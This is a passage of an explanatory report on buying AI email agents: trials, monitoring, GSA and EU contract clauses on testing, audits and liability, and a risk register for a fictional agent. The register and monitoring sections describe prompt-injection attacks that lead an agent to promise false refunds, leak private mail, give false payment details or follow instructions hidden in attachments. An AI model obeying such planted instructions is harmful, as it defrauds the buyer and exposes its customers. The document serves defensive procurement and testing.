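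The buyer can then run the kind of trial described earlier for the rows marked "test first". The trial should use the same service that staff will use. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model wouldn't show how that service behaves.

A staged release limits the damage from anything the trial missed. A company with 200 mailboxes could begin with ten and only let the agent write drafts, then allow replies within a single conversation, and later add more mailboxes. But a month without incidents in the first stage shouldn't improve any evidence grade, because it may only mean that nobody attacked.

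Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C recommends keeping enough records to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign. Teams in the email contest often needed many submissions before their first success, which would give an attentive operator plenty of warning. However, the operator would get no such warning if the attacker practised on a private copy of the system. Alerts are also of little use unless someone reads them and has the authority to switch the agent off.

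### What public purchasing rules require

Two sets of public contract terms are useful models for private buyers, although neither was written mainly for adversarial testing.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, issued a contract clause on language models at the end of September 2026. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", which lets officials use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, and overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's own agreements.

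The government may run automated assessments of a model's safety, truthfulness, bias and any other factor it chooses. Neither Will nor Zava describes any duty on the contractor to attack its own system, adaptively or otherwise. The clause therefore lets an agency test the model, but a contractor could apparently comply without doing any adversarial testing.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come closer to requiring such tests. The supplier must test the system before delivery, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test in the buyer's environment. An annex on robustness and security calls for resilience against outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, for example by tampering with training data or using inputs designed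 to cause mistakes.

That annex closely follows Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Both texts call for measures against attacks where appropriate, but neither specifies how strong an attacker the supplier must test against, so a supplier could probably cite a static test as evidence of compliance.

The clauses are voluntary, and Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that private companies may find them useful too. They are a working document, not the European Commission's official position. An email assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk, so its buyer might start from the shorter version for systems that aren't high-risk. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes this version as customisable.

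In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells complains that the latest revision changed almost nothing about accuracy, robustness and security. He had criticised the previous version in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, partly because an annex left the measures for human oversight undefined. The robustness annex has the same weakness, since the buyer has to fill in the measures. Buyers without expertise may write something vague, but those who know what to ask for can require an adaptive test that specifies the attacker, budget and definition of success.

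David C aligned the NCSC's advice with TS 104 223, a baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, but the advice isn't a purchasing rule. His post is more about design and monitoring than testing.

### Contract terms and their limits

**Disclosure.** A buyer can require the vendor to list every route by which outsiders' text reaches the system and the tests it has run on each. The buyer should accept "none" as an answer about tests, or vendors will have a reason to hide gaps. GSA's June draft exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), but a list of untested routes needn't reveal any of these. This contract term gives the buyer a remedy if the vendor conceals a known gap, but it can't reveal a threat the vendor has never thought of.

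The GSA clause gives agencies the right to test the system in the form their own users have, and contractors must make "best efforts" to provide the tools. The June draft also let the government keep its test data and methods secret (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The right covers "automated" assessments, which could include an AI attacker that adapts but might not include human red-teamers. A private buyer should name both in the contract and check that the company supplying the underlying model also permits the testing.

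The European Commission clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification to the system. The buyer pays for the auditor, and also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. A newly published attack that breaks similar products doesn't modify the system, so the buyer might have to wait for the next yearly audit. A better term would also allow a retest after a relevant new attack.

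Under the same clauses, a supplier that has reason to think its system no longer complies must correct it immediately. After an audit, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for corrections. A vendor can promise to switch off an affected feature within a day and supply a fix within a month, though it can't honestly promise to eliminate prompt injection by a certain date. The buyer should test that fix with new variations of the attack. The right to stop using the product also helps. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems.

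GSA contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less reliable. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the weaker model for some time. Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. A successful new attack on an unchanged product might not have to be reported under either rule. A private contract can cover such attacks by requiring the vendor to tell the buyer whenever it learns of one that could work on the buyer's system.

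Before a GSA contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, with an overlap of at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the withdrawal, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tools to close the same day, so a buyer that relied on them would have had to replace them while testing new models.

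Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 suddenly, so a notice period would not have helped customers. A buyer that can't manage without its agent needs a second model or a manual procedure ready. A second model needs its own evidence in the register.

**Liability.** The GSA clause makes a contractor liable for the cost of decommissioning a system after certain terminations, up to 25 per cent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, that is at most $500,000, and it does not cover what an attacker stole. The indemnity in the European Commission clauses covers third-party claims over data protection or intellectual property. It might cover a claim by customers whose data the agent leaked, but not money the buyer paid to a fraudster. The contract should name such losses specifically.

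A vendor's promise to pay is also worth no more than its assets and insurance. The buyer should ask its own insurer, in writing, whether its policy covers a payment or data leak caused by a hijacked agent. A policy may treat fraud, hacking and employees' mistakes differently, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

### Do these demands favour large vendors?

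Detailed security demands can delay useful products and shut out small companies that can't afford a red team or a legal department. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft could have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. The coalition represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in lighter rules. But it is hard to dismiss its objection that most contractors build on another company's model and can't force that company to disclose information or change its terms.

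PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA softened the draft, and that some earlier critics were relieved by the revision but still worried about how it would work in practice.

There is little evidence yet about how the new clause affects small vendors. In October 2026, GSA signed its first direct contract with a small business under OneGov, its programme of government-wide technology deals (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). This contract provides almost no evidence about the clause, but it does show that a small company can win a direct contract. Because it was the first, it also suggests that earlier direct deals favoured larger companies.

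The objection is strongest against a rule that requires the same expensive tests for every product. The register avoids this by accepting minor threats without a test. Disclosure costs little, and a small vendor can honestly write "none" where a large one might give an impressive but irrelevant percentage. The buyer can also pay for a trial or share the cost with other customers. Some automated attacks, such as AutoRISE, are also cheap to run.

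Vendors may even find specific requirements easier to meet than vague ones. The coalition cites M-25-22, a White House memo that tells agencies buying AI to state clear and specific requirements. "Test against an attacker who has 100 attempts and can see the agent's replies" is clearer than "achieve an appropriate level of robustness".

Delaying deployment for testing also loses staff time. If an agent would save staff 50 hours a week, a six-week test loses 300 hours. Restricting the agent often loses less, because the company can start using the safer functions at once and test the others later.

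A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a small buyer. Zava recommends that private companies copy the structure of the GSA clause but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. If the vendor rejects every term, the buyer can still limit the agent's permissions, which usually matters more than a clause that compensates it after the damage is done.

### The register for the fictional email agent

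The fictional vendor had retrained its filter since testing it, so all its evidence was out of date. Suppose it reruns the 1,000 old injections at the buyer's request and 2 get through again. The buyer can now record a static test for attacks in the text of English emails:

| Threat | Evidence | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied injection makes the agent summarise a newsletter wrongly | Static test | Minor | Accept |
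| An employee jailbreaks the agent into writing something offensive for their own amusement | None | Minor | Accept |
| An attacker rewrites an email until the agent promises a false refund | Static test | Serious | Test first: run a trial with 14 skilled attackers |
| An attacker does the same in French | None | Serious | Test first: include French in the trial |
| An attacker rewrites an email until the agent sends out private mail | Static test | Severe | Restrict: require approval for any reply that draws on old mail |
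| An email makes the agent give staff false payment details for a supplier | Static test | Severe | Restrict: confirm changes by phone, using a number already on file |
| Instructions in an attachment, image or linked page hijack the agent | None | Severe | Do not buy: leave these features off |
| An email makes the agent delete the mailbox | Excluded by design | Severe | Accept: the buyer has checked that the agent can't delete mail |

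Now suppose all 14 attackers fail in English, but three of them get a false refund in French. The English row moves up to "adaptive test", and the buyer lets the agent answer refund requests in English while staff monitor its replies. The French row becomes a known weakness, so the agent only drafts replies to French emails, and a person sends them.

The two restricted rows also need new grades. The agent can no longer send old mail without approval, so the remaining danger is that an employee approves a reply that leaks it. The buyer can test this by adding a few harmless fake leaks to the approval queue. For payment details, the phone call protects the company only if staff make it every time, which the buyer can check in its records.

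Each row also needs a date and the product version it describes. If the vendor retrains the filter again or changes the model behind the agent, the English refund row goes back to "none" until someone repeats the tests. The attachment row stays at "none" no matter how many months pass without an incident.
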